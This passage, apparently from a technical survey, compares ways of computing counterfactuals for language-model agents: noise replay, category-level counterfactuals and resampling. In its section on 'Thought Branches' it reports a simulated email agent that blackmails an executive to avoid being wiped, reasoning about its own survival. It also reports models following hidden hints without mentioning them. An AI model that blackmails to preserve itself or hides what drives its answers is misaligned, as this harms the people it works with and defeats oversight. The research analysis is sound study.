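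In both versions, most of Llama's men had the same or a lower income after becoming women, and most of its women had the same or a higher income after becoming men. The original records did not show this, since the median income was the same for both sexes. Fresh samples could also reveal such an effect on average, if the attributes before the edit stay fixed. Replay adds a comparison for each person, and a game researcher might want the same kind of comparison to learn what one particular agent would have done.

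### Experiments with inferred noise

Ravfogel and colleagues used inferred noise to look for side effects of changes to GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, both now old models. They used MEMIT, a method that edits facts stored in a model's weights, to change the Louvre's stored location from Paris to Rome and that of koalas from Australia to New Zealand. They also steered internal representations towards honesty or from male to female, and compared LLaMA3 with its instruction-tuned version.

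In each pair of models, the original continued the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens. The noise behind each continuation was then inferred and replayed in the changed model. Few of the sentences related to the intended change, so a precise change should have left almost all of them unchanged. The MEMIT edits came closest, with edit distances of 10–15% of the text, while steering and instruction tuning altered more. Even the koala edit had odd effects. In one continuation, it moved a moth from south-eastern Mexico to "south-eastern Switzerland and northern Italy".

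Edit distance can overstate such side effects. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that small differences in token choice build up as the text goes on. A large distance may therefore come from a single early switch between two almost equally likely words.

They also tested the Louvre edit on 75 sentences in which the original model had mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. After replay, 54.6% of the sentences placed the museum in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Other details often changed with the city. For example, a Louvre founded in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre became one founded in 1108 by Pope Hadrian.

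The 45.4% does not measure how often the edit failed. By the inequality above, if the preceding text is the same, observing "Paris" makes it at least as likely to appear at that position in the replay as in a fresh sample from the edited model. Part of the figure may therefore reflect the inferred noise rather than what the edited model usually writes. Three of the thirteen prompts behind these sentences also already named Paris. Fresh samples from the edited model with the same prompts would help separate these effects.

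### Scaling the noise

The noise can also serve to control how similar a new text is to an old one. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) rewrite students' texts so that they would earn a given score but still resemble the original. They infer the noise from the student's text, change the target score in the prompt, and replay the noise multiplied by a factor β:

token = argmax_v [λ_v + β g_v]

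Setting β = 1 gives ordinary replay, and setting β = 0 makes the model write its most probable token. A higher β made the rewrites more similar to the original but less likely to earn the intended score. On summaries of reading passages, adding noise with β = 0.1 to a Llama model trained for the task raised similarity from 0.324 to 0.391 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement between intended and judged scores (1 is perfect) fell only from 0.688 to 0.668. On longer essays, β = 0.05 raised similarity from 0.224 to 0.477 but lowered agreement from 0.608 to 0.404.

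How much the noise contributes depends on the prompt. When McNichols and colleagues replayed the full noise in an untrained Llama model, similarity was 0.612 if the prompt contained the student's text and 0.331 if it did not. Asking the same model for a minimal edit without replay gave 0.314. The noise is also only a stand-in, because students do not write by adding Gumbel noise to logits. If a model had sampled the text itself using Gumbel noise, the inferred values could be the real ones.

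Scaling the noise makes replay less suitable for explaining an agent's action. Replaying a run in an unchanged scene should reproduce the original action, but with β below 1 it may not. Suppose the agent faced the bear, which it does with probability 0.2. With β = 0.1, it would face the bear again only if the noise for option 1 exceeded the noise for option 2 by at least 9.2. This is so rare that the agent would nearly always hide in the replay, even though neither the agent nor the scene had changed.

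### Inserted words and closed models

Replay matches noise to tokens by position. Suppose the agent in a free-text game typed "hide behind the tree", but in the changed situation its command begins "hide quietly". The noise that helped select "behind" has already been used for the second word, so the third word gets the noise that favoured "the". From there on, the noise favours the original words one place too early, and the rest of the command may resemble the original no more than a fresh sample would.

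A researcher's edit need not cause this problem. In the definition Chatzi and colleagues use, the edited beginning can have any length, and replay continues with the noise for the next original position. This is why they could delete "trusty" without disturbing the rest of the story. But when the model adds or drops a word during replay, the method does not realign the noise with the text.

This problem especially affects agents that write out their reasoning before they answer. If the answer "2" was the 41st token in the bear scene but the answer in the lion scene is the 57th, the noise that favoured "2" is applied to a word in the middle of the lion scene's reasoning. The final choice then depends on noise that had nothing to do with the original answer, and the choice's distribution may be close to the interventional one.

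Replay also requires access to the model's internals. Recording the noise requires control of the sampler during the original run, and inferring it afterwards requires the logits of the whole vocabulary at every position. Many commercial models offer neither. McNichols and colleagues could apply their method to open Llama and Qwen models, but used Anthropic's Claude models only as baselines that received written instructions.

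In a menu game, one can partly get around this by running the agent many times in each situation to estimate the probability of each option. The formula for P(i again) contains only these probabilities, and with 1,000 runs per situation, the standard error of each is at most 0.016. This method treats the whole reply, including any reasoning, as a single draw from the menu. The resulting counterfactual therefore applies to an imagined sampler that picks an option directly, not the one that wrote the agent's reply token by token.

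## The case for reasoning about what an action means

Token-by-token replay raised the probability that the agent faces the lion from 0.40 to 0.80, because the agent had written "2" when it hid from the bear. Pona and colleagues instead want caution with the bear to make caution with the lion more likely. Their method, abstract counterfactuals, carries over a category of the observed action, such as "cautious", and lets the wording vary. They presented it in 2025 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

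### Two objections to inferring from tokens

In a menu game, noise that favoured "2" in front of the bear also favours "2" in front of the lion, even though option 2 is now to face the animal. If the lion menu had listed a cautious option second, the same noise would have made the agent look consistently cautious. The counterfactual answer therefore depends on how the game's author ordered the options.

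Menus also differ in length. Pona and colleagues argue that if the lion scene had a fourth option, its noise would be undefined, because the bear scene had no such option. This part of the objection is weaker. The agent's choice among three options carries no information about the noise for a fourth, so one could draw fresh Gumbel noise for it. The calculation would then be possible, but the noise for the other three options would still be assigned by option number.

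In a free-text game, an agent that typed "hide behind the tree" in the woods might type "crouch in the long grass" in the jungle. The commands mean nearly the same thing but share only the word "the", so noise that made "hide" and "tree" more likely does not make the second command more likely. Conversely, "take the knife" can be theft in a shop and a sensible precaution in the woods. According to Pona and colleagues, such shifts in meaning sometimes lead to "biased or meaningless counterfactuals".

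Both objections are much weaker where tokens keep their meaning. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* still replays each token's Gumbel noise, for an agent that configures a mobile network. The agent must write its configuration in a fixed format, with entries for the scheduler, the number of devices, the traffic load and the duration, so a scheduler's name means the same thing whatever the operator asked for.

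### The model and its three steps

Pona and colleagues add a category Y to the situation S and the action A:

A = f_A(S, U_A) and Y = f_Y(A, S, U_Y)

The action is the whole continuation. The situation enters the second equation because the category of an action such as "2" depends on the menu. The noise U_Y allows for ambiguous actions such as "Back away with the spear raised", which could be read as cautious or bold.

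Suppose the agent took action a, of category y, in situation s. Computing the counterfactual for s′ then takes three steps.

1. Infer the noise behind the observed category. By Bayes' rule, P(u | s, a, y) = P(y | s, a, u) P(u) / P(y | s, a).
2. Predict the category in the changed situation: P_cf(y′) = Σ_u P(u | s, a, y) P(y′ | s′, u). The agent has not yet acted in s′, so P(y′ | s′, u) is an average over everything it might do there.
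3. Return from categories to actions: P_cf(a′) = Σ_{y′} P_cf(y′) · P(y′ | s′, a′) P(a′ | s′) / P(y′ | s′).

The fraction in the third step is the probability of each action given category y′, again by Bayes' rule. An action therefore gains weight to the extent that it belongs to categories the second step made more likely.

The method uses only the category of the observed action. An agent that ran from the bear gets the same counterfactual as one that hid, because both actions fall in the "cautious" category.

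### Where the noise has to be

If we read these formulas literally, they do not update the noise distribution when the category of every action is fixed. In the bear scene, hiding is cautious whatever the value of U_Y. We therefore learn nothing about U_Y from observing that the agent hid and that hiding is cautious, and the first step leaves the noise distribution unchanged. The second step gives each category its ordinary probability in s′, and the third returns the interventional distribution, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. This derivation is not in the paper.

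The problem affects every MACHIAVELLI game, because the annotators' labels are fixed. Pona and colleagues describe the label's distribution, given the scene and the action, as degenerate, meaning one value has all the probability. Yet in their MACHIAVELLI examples, observing a harmful action raises the probability of harmful options in another scene.

Their results make sense if the noise belongs to the combined step from situation to category:

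Y = h(S, V), with P(y | s) = Σ_a P(a | s) P(y | s, a)

Here V stands for everything random between the scene and the category, including the agent's choice of action. Learning that the agent was cautious is now informative about V, even though each action's label is fixed. The paper's proof of its averaging result fits this reading, because its formula for the category's probability depends on the noise and, implicitly, on the situation, but doesn't include the action.

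The combined step also suits the method's purpose better. In the literal version, U_Y describes the uncertainty of whoever classifies the action. If two readers disagree about the raised spear, carrying over U_Y preserves how one of them judges such cases. The randomness that made the agent cautious is in U_A, which this version discards.

However, V does not correspond to any random number in the model's sampler. Suppose the agent does pick option numbers by the Gumbel-max rule. In the token-level calculation, an agent that hid from the bear had a 0.20 probability of being cautious with the lion, and an agent that ran had a probability of 1. Hiding has probability 0.5 and running 0.3, so cautious agents as a group would stay cautious with probability (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 1)/0.8 = 0.50, which is lower than the 0.60 of a fresh run. The claim that caution should carry over is an assumption about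 how to describe the agent, and examining the sampler could not confirm it.

### The bear and the lion by category

We can now work through the example with the noise in the combined step. Hiding and running are cautious, so the probability of a cautious action in front of the bear is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. In front of the lion, options 1 and 3 are cautious, so the probability is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The probability of the other category, bold, rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

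If Gumbel noise decides between the categories, the formula for repeating an observed choice gives

P(cautious again) = 1 / [0.8 × (1 + max(0.2/0.8, 0.4/0.6))] = 0.75

With only two categories, counterfactual stability is enough to determine this figure. If the observed category has probability p in s and q in s′, it recurs with probability q/p when it has become less likely, and with certainty otherwise:

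P(same category) = min(1, q/p)

Each MACHIAVELLI label is either present or absent, so the formula covers any single label, and the shape of the Gumbel distribution makes no difference.

To get probabilities for individual actions, we divide the 0.75 between the two cautious options in proportion to their ordinary probabilities, 0.2 and 0.4. Option 1 gets 0.25 and option 3 gets 0.50. Option 2, the only bold one, gets the remaining 0.25.

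| Observed with the bear | Option 1 (cautious) | Option 2 (face the lion) | Option 3 (cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Bold | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Not known | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If we learn that the agent hid from the bear, the probability that it would have faced the lion now falls from 0.40 to 0.25. An agent that faced the bear would certainly have faced the lion, because facing the bear makes boldness more likely.

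### Why samples are enough

The three steps use the probability of each category in the two situations. One can estimate these probabilities by running the agent many times in each situation and classifying what it writes, without access to the model's logits or random numbers.

The third formula does contain P(a′ | s′), the model's probability of an entire text, which a closed model does not reveal. But samples from s′ already occur in proportion to that probability, so it is enough to reweight them. For M samples, the weight of sample a_m is

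w_m = (1/M) Σ_{y′} P_cf(y′) · P(y′ | s′, a_m) / P(y′ | s′)

and the weights add up to 1 if one estimates P(y′ | s′) from the same samples. Suppose that ten runs of the lion scene happen to match the agent's true probabilities, with option 1 twice and options 2 and 3 four times each. The six cautious runs share 0.75, so each has a weight of 0.125. The four bold runs share 0.25, or 0.0625 each. Adding up the weights for each option gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 again. To produce a single counterfactual text, one draws one of the sampled texts with these weights.

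Beckers (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that repeated runs can estimate a model's output distribution when there are few possible outputs, as in multiple-choice or yes/no questions, but not when there are many. Grouping outputs into categories helps because, although an agent in a free-text game may have thousands of ways to type that it hides, a few hundred samples can show how often it is cautious. Those samples can't give the probability of each command, so the counterfactual distribution over actions remains a weighted collection of the texts that happened to be sampled.

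### Averaging over what might have been observed

Pona and colleagues prove that their counterfactual distributions average out to the interventional one. Write P_u(a′) for the result of the second and third steps when the noise has the fixed value u. Averaging over the noise as it was before any observation gives

Σ_u P(u) P_u(a′) = Σ_{y′} [Σ_u P(u) P(y′ | s′, u)] · P(y′ | s′, a′) P(a′ | s′) / P(y′ | s′)

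The bracket is the ordinary probability of y′ in the changed situation, so it cancels the denominator. This leaves the sum over y′ of P(y′ | s′, a′) P(a′ | s′), which equals P(a′ | s′) because every action has some category.

In the example, the agent is cautious with the bear with probability 0.8 and bold with probability 0.2. Weighting the first two rows of the table by these probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 for option 1, 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.40 for option 2, and 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40 for option 3. The method therefore only divides the model's behaviour in the lion scene between agents that were cautious with the bear and agents that were bold, without making agents more cautious overall.

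This property is a useful check on an implementation, since a program whose results do not average out in this way has a mistake or too few samples. But the property holds for any set of categories and any noise distribution, and even for the literal reading that never updates anything. Token-level replay also has it, so the check cannot show which of the two methods gives the right answer.

### Labels, classifiers and discovered topics

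Someone has to supply the categories. For MACHIAVELLI, Pona and colleagues use the benchmark's moral labels, such as killing, deception and trespassing.

If texts have no labels, one can train a classifier on similar texts that do. For experiments outside games, Pona and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to recognise the profession of the person in a biography and the emotion in a Reddit comment. The emotion data consist of 58,000 comments, labelled using 27 emotion categories and a neutral one. The profession classifier reached an F1 score of 0.85 and the emotion classifier 0.63. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

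A classifier returns probabilities, which the third step can use directly. In the lion scene, a clearly cautious text has its weight multiplied by 0.75/0.6 = 1.25, and a clearly bold one by 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. If the classifier gives a text a 0.9 probability of being cautious, the factor is 0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 0.625, or about 1.19. A classifier that could not tell the texts apart and gave each a 0.6 probability of being cautious would leave all the weights unchanged. Such uncertainty pulls the counterfactual towards the interventional distribution. A confidently wrong classifier is worse, because it moves weight to the wrong texts.

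The other source of categories is a second language model. Pona and colleagues sample continuations from the observed and the changed situation, put them in a single list, and prompt GPT-4o mini to divide the list into groups by meaning, each with a title and a short description. They then give the model each continuation separately, and it outputs the number of the best-fitting group. They use its probabilities for the group numbers as the category probabilities. Because OpenAI's interface reports only the 20 most likely tokens, they discard tokens that are not valid group numbers and add an "Other" category.

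They decided against an existing method that groups two texts if each implies the other. That method works for specific claims, such as answers to factual questions, but two stories about a cautious hunter rarely imply each other.

Discovered categories do not require anyone to decide in advance what matters, but they depend on which situations are compared. The list contains texts from both situations, so comparing the bear with a lion may produce different categories from comparing it with a deer. The same act of hiding could count as "cautious" in one comparison and "silent" in the other. The model might also sort the texts by setting, with bear stories in some groups and lion stories in others. The observed category would then have probability zero in the lion scene, and none of the lion categories could have occurred in the bear scene. Under the Gumbel-max rule, the observation would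 carry no information about the lion scene, so the result would be the interventional distribution.

### How the choice of categories changes the answer

Different sets of sensible categories can lead to different predictions. Suppose that option 1 in the lion scene is to hide and option 3 is to run. We could put hiding and running in separate categories instead of calling both cautious. The probability of hiding falls from 0.5 to 0.2, that of running rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and that of facing the animal rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The table shows the predictions for the agent that hid from the bear when Gumbel noise is applied to different sets of categories. As before, these figures are a worked example and do not come from the paper.

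| Categories | Option 1 (hide) | Option 2 (face the lion) | Option 3 (run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option number | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Cautious, bold | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Hide, run, face | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| One category for all actions | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The method gives the same result as token-level replay for a one-token answer if every option number is its own category, and it gives the interventional distribution if all actions share one category. The probability of facing the lion is 0.25 with two categories and 0.35 with three. With three categories, hiding is twice as likely as in a fresh run, but running no longer counts as a way of staying cautious, so some probability moves from running to facing the lion.

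Pona and colleagues present this dependence as an advantage, since it lets users ask about the features they care about. Whether an agent would have stayed cautious and whether it would have stayed hidden are different questions, and they can reasonably have different answers. An explanation should therefore always name its categories. For example, "This agent would probably not have faced the lion" is incomplete without the stated assumption that the agent's caution would carry over.

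Actions with several labels are also hard to handle. MACHIAVELLI's thirteen moral labels allow 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, far too many to estimate from samples, so a researcher will usually take one label at a time. But an action can be both deceptive and harmless, and taking each label separately may then lead to different options in the changed scene, with no rule for combining the results.

As Beckers describes it, token-level replay estimates what the output might have been in the changed situation if it had also been close to the observed output. Abstract counterfactuals also require closeness but measure it by category. McNichols and colleagues do the reverse when they rewrite students' texts for a new score, changing the category and trying to preserve the wording. To explain why the agent hid, one wants to know how it would have behaved, whatever words it used.

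### The price in samples

Pona and colleagues call the need for repeated sampling the most important limitation of their method. Generating the counterfactuals took about four hours for each combination of model, type of category and dataset on one NVIDIA A40 graphics card, and training each classifier took about another hour. The models were small. OLMo-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, for example, have roughly a billion parameters each. Using discovered categories adds calls to the second model. With 100 samples from each situation, it takes one call to propose the groups and 200 to assign the texts to them.

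Common categories can be estimated with a manageable number of samples. With 1,000 runs in each scene, the estimate of 0.75 for the cautious agent has a standard error of about 0.02. If an open model plays a menu game and answers with a single token, one can add up the softmax probabilities of the options in each category instead of sampling.

Rare categories are much harder, and they include actions that most need explaining. Suppose an agent in a free-text game killed another character, and the probability of killing is 0.01 in the observed scene and 0.02 in the changed one. Since killing became more likely, min(1, q/p) is 1, and the counterfactual agent kills with certainty. All the weight therefore goes to samples from the changed scene that contain a killing. On average, two of every 100 samples will contain one, and the probability that none of the 100 will is 0.13. A 95% chance of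 finding at least one killing takes 149 samples, and showing how the killings vary would take thousands.

The estimated ratio is also fragile. If the agent happened to kill twice in 100 runs of the observed scene and once in 100 runs of the changed scene, the estimated probability that it would kill again would be 0.5 instead of 1. A broader category such as "physical harm" would be easier to estimate, but it would group a shove with a murder.

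## The case for sampling again from the changed situation

Token-by-token replay gives a probability of 0.80 that the agent would have faced the lion, and carrying over its caution gives 0.25. Beckers defends the 0.40 of a fresh run. In his view a language model that samples is truly random, so to find out what it would have done with another prompt, one runs it on that prompt. He calls this the simple semantics of counterfactuals. If the agent took action a in situation s, the probability that it would have taken a′ in s′ is

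P_cf(a′ | s, a, s′) = P(a′ | s′)

Neither s nor a appears on the right side of the equation, so the agent's probabilities in the lion scene are the same whether it hid from the bear, ran from it or faced it: 0.20 for option 1, 0.40 for option 2 (facing the lion) and 0.40 for option 3. Nobody disputes this rule for a model that always picks its most probable token, and Beckers extends it to models that sample.

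### Causal models with chance inside them

In a structural causal model, all the randomness is in the noise terms. Beckers instead uses a nondeterministic causal model, which consists of a set of variables, a graph showing each variable's direct causes (its parents), and a probability distribution for each variable given its parents. This model has no noise terms because the action itself is random.

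With no noise to infer, an observation changes only the distribution for the situation that was observed. Under Beckers's rule, a variable that took the value x would take it again if its parents had the same values, and it keeps its original distribution for any other parent values. Seeing the agent hide changes its distribution for the bear scene from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) to (0, 1, 0). The distribution for the lion scene does not change, because the observed play shows only how chance turned out in front of the bear.

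An agent's reply usually has many tokens, and the later ones also depend on the earlier ones. Beckers proves that the simple semantics still holds:

1. The probability of a reply to the new prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it.
2. Those earlier tokens include the whole prompt, so the prompt is among the parents of every token in the reply.
3. The new prompt differs from the old one somewhere. No token in the new reply therefore has the same parent values as a token in the observed reply.
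4. By the rule, every factor in the product keeps its original value, and so does the product.

This is true even if the agent begins its answer to the lion with the same words it used for the bear, because "lion" is still in the prompt.

The proof requires the changed text to remain a direct cause of everything that follows. Beckers notes that the result does not carry over to Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Whether it applies to a game agent therefore depends on how much of the past is in the prompt. Suppose that both the bear scene and the lion scene lead to the same river, and that the agent swam across in the observed play. If the prompt at the river still mentions the animal, it differs from the observed prompt, and the agent's choice is sampled again. If the prompt contains only the current scene, the direct causes of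 the choice are the same as in the observed play, so Beckers's rule makes the agent swim with certainty.

### Tuesday and Wednesday

One could object that a language model isn't random, because it runs on a deterministic machine and its sampler computes pseudo-random numbers from a starting value, the seed. On this view, the noise in each run had specific values, and a counterfactual should keep them.

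Beckers answers with an example. Suppose the sampler takes its seed from the time of execution, and someone ran the model on a Tuesday. We can ask what the model would most likely have written if the prompt had been different, and what it would most likely have written if the prompt had been different and the day had been Wednesday. On the literal reading, these questions have entirely different answers, although the day of the week has nothing to do with either prompt. The same is true of processor time or any other source of the seed. Beckers adds that computer scientists usually interpret programs that draw random numbers in terms of probability distributions, and leave out how the machine produces the numbers.

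A researcher who saved the state of the generator can still answer the literal question by replaying Tuesday's run, and might want to when looking for a bug. But the answer is about the sampler as much as the agent, and the time on the clock is a poor explanation of why an agent hid from a bear.

The simple semantics is also easy to apply because it requires only the ability to prompt the model, so one can use it to test an agent's claims about itself. For example, one can ask the agent that hid, "What would you have done if there had been a lion?" and compare its answer with what happens in a few hundred runs of the lion scene.

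### Cutting the reasoning at a sentence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and one can sample again from any point in it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed this method in *Thought Anchors* to measure the influence of single sentences in reasoning about mathematics problems.

1. Keep the text before the sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times.
2. Keep the sentence as well and let the model continue another 100 times.
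3. From the first group, drop the continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning.
4. Compare the final answers in the two groups by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p′(a) log(p′(a)/p(a)), where p′ is the distribution without the sentence and p the distribution with it. The divergence is 0 if the two are the same.

The third step can make a large difference. Suppose the agent in the woods begins its reasoning with "The bear has not seen me yet", and after this sentence it hides with probability 0.8, faces the bear with probability 0.1 and runs with probability 0.1. In continuations sampled from before the sentence, it hides with the scene's usual probability of 0.5, faces the bear with 0.2 and runs with 0.3. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.23. But if 40% of the continuations from before the sentence open with nearly the same thought, the agent hides in only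 30% of the rest, and the divergence is 0.60 when only the rest are counted.

Bogdan and colleagues used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, on ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They analysed one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, and the solutions averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt changed the final answer more than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. The pattern was similar in a smaller Llama model.

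An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. It rates calculations as most important because it misses decisions that affect the answer only later. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence began a conversion to decimal. Continuations from that point reached the correct answer, 19, far more often. The older method misses this effect because it forces an answer before the model has done the conversion.

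A sentence can also score low even though the model used it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that a strong model working through a logical expression may reach the right answer from wherever one cuts its reasoning. In that case no single sentence is necessary, including those the model used.

### Why an agent turned to blackmail

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, applied the method to an agent's decision. In their simulated scenario, an AI agent called Alex handles a company's email. Alex reads that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 runs in which the agent resorted to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, and drew 100 continuations for every sentence of the reasoning. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance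 to explicit blackmail.

Removing a sentence once is often not enough, because the model may write the same thing a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure two quantities:

- **Resilience** is the number of times one has to resample before the content stays away. After each round, they look for the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original. If it is close enough, they resample again from there.
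- **Effect** is the divergence between the outcomes with the sentence and the outcomes of continuations in which nothing similar appears at any later point.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", scored lowest on resilience, at about one to four rounds. Their effect was also tiny, a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. If the only outcomes were blackmail and no blackmail, at about even odds, a divergence of 0.003 would be a shift of four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

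The result for plans follows partly from how it is measured, because a run that never again mentions anything like threatening the executive can hardly end in a threat. The result for self-preservation doesn't have this problem, since a model can easily blackmail someone without first saying that it wants to survive.

Even so, the experiment does not show that the threat of being wiped was irrelevant. Macar and colleagues call it a null finding and note that something inside the model could influence the decision without appearing in the text. The prompt also stayed the same throughout, so it still contained the emails about the wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the agent's ability to pursue its goals. To find out whether the threat mattered, one would have to remove it from the emails and sample again.

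An influence can also be spread over many sentences, so testing one sentence at a time could easily miss it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 cases in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, moved the first few sentences of its reasoning to a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 answers. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

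### Why the model should write the new text

Instead of resampling, a researcher could write a new sentence and insert it. Macar and colleagues compared the two approaches using sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other thoughts that might deter blackmail. They wrote some of the inserted sentences by hand and took others from another model or from a different run of the same model. To resample, they had the model generate many sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

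Inserted sentences mostly had effects near zero, while the model's own sentences reduced blackmail by up to 100%. In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored about a quarter of the inserted sentences, compared with 11.4% of their own. For example, after the handwritten insertion "Actually, I'm not sure about this", the model continued writing about the executive's keycard. Inserting text that the model would not have written at that point also creates a situation that doesn't occur in real runs, so the model's reaction is weak evidence of how it normally decides.

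The advantage did not hold on mathematics problems, where the models ignored 32.3% of their own sentences and only 9.2% of the handwritten ones. Longer insertions can also have a strong effect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* combined the prompt for one decision with the start of an agent's reasoning about another, in 396 pairs where the agent had chosen different actions. On average, the agent gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action from the decision that supplied the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action from the decision that supplied the prompt. Pasting the bear reasoning into the lion scene might therefore make the agent more cautious, but this would measure the influence of the pasted text.

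If the model would never express doubt at a given point, resampling cannot show what effect doubt would have had there, because no sample will contain it.

### Agents that act over several steps

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) extends resampling from sentences to the steps of an agent's run. Shah keeps the steps before a chosen one, redraws that step from the same model, and lets the agent continue to the end. He repeats this many times and compares the outcomes with that of the observed run. But redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero. He tested the method on synthetic examples with known causes, and his demonstrations used simulated tools.

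Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows how serious the problem is with a four-step run. The first and third steps are irrelevant. The second retrieves information and takes the value 0 or 1 with equal probability. The fourth is a tool call that copies the second with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite value. The score is the average of the second and fourth values, and in the observed run both were 1. The first two columns of figures below are Mahale's. The last column, which is not in any of the papers, applies the comparison used by Bogdan and colleagues, with fresh continuations both after keeping the step and after redrawing it.

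| Step | Redrawn, compared with the observed run | Redrawn, later noise kept | Redrawn, compared with kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| 3. Irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Comparing new continuations with the observed run makes an irrelevant step look exactly as important as the retrieval. Reusing the original sampling noise fixes this. Comparing two groups of new continuations, one from the original situation and one from the changed situation, also fixes it and works with any model that can be prompted.

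Chance differences can mislead in simpler tests too. *AGORA* (2026) tests whether an agent can safely forget a past step by sampling the next action four times with the step in the prompt and four times without it. The step's score is the fraction of the four pairs that differ. In the bear scene, two runs from the same prompt differ 62% of the time, so a step that has no effect on the action would still score 0.62 on average. Subtracting the rate at which two runs with the full prompt differ would correct for this.

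*Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of ten documents that a search agent found and replays the run from that step. It attributes every later difference to the missing document, which is valid only if the agent would have repeated the original run exactly with the document still there. In a text-based game, the same test would also require restoring the game's state before continuing.

### How many samples it takes

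If an agent faces the lion with probability 0.4, the share of 100 runs in which it does so has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 0.05. Comparing two conditions takes many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between probabilities p and q at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

runs. For 0.4 and 0.5 this is about 385. With 100 runs in each condition, as in the two studies of reasoning, one can reliably detect only differences of about 0.2. Dropping continuations with a similar meaning reduces the number further, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than ten remain. Testing all 144 sentences of a typical solution at the 5% level would also flag about seven by chance.

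Resampling a 144-sentence solution with 100 continuations per sentence takes 14,400 continuations. If each continuation is, on average, half as long as the 4,200-token solution, the total is about 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation as the method's main limitation.

The same researchers also tried a design that needed less computation, in which a small model decided whether to invite job applicants to an interview. They collected 500 runs for each version of a résumé, drew one continuation from each sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings across runs. For one résumé, remarking that the applicant was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of an invitation by 5.9 percentage points. A game researcher could group sentences about danger or reward across many plays in the same way, but the results would describe an average play rather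 than a particular one.

### Tendencies and the play that was observed

Someone who asks why this agent hid from this bear may not be satisfied with an account of what such agents usually do. In Mahale's example, the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval in one run out of ten. If the noise in such a run stays the same, changing the retrieval also flips the tool call, and the score remains 0.5. The retrieval therefore made no difference to that run's score, but comparing fresh continuations gives it an effect of 0.45 because it usually does make a difference.

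A defender of Beckers's position can reply that the objection assumes hidden noise with a definite value. If the agent's choice was truly random, there is no fact about how the same draw would have turned out in front of the lion. Resampling can still take account of much of the observed play, because everything the agent wrote before the cut stays in the prompt. With a late cut, the counterfactual is therefore about an agent that has already had those thoughts.

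The observed action can also be evidence about something other than the noise, such as which model played. Suppose it was one of two equally likely models. One hides from the bear with probability 0.9 and faces the lion with probability 0.1, while the other has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7. Together they hide from the bear half the time and face the lion 40% of the time, as in the running example. If we see the agent hide, the first model becomes nine times as likely as the second, and the probability of facing the lion falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.16. This is compatible with the simple semantics, because hiding is evidence about which model was playing. If we had known the model from the start, seeing it hide would not have changed its probability of facing the lion.

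## What should be carried over from the observed play?

The agent hid from the bear, and we want to know whether it would have faced the lion. Resampling carries over nothing from the observed choice, replay carries over the noise that produced the token "2", and abstract counterfactuals carry over the agent's caution.

| Carried over from the bear scene | Option 1 (cautious) | Option 2 (face the lion) | Option 3 (cautious) |
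|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Noise behind the token (Gumbel-max) | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| The category "cautious" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Given the same observation, one method makes the chance of facing the lion twice what it would be in a fresh run, and another makes it more than a third lower. No experiment can decide between them directly, because nobody can rewind the play and replace the bear with a lion. We can still check whether each answer is coherent and how much it depends on assumptions. The bear and lion calculations are worked examples and do not come from the papers.

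### What reruns leave open

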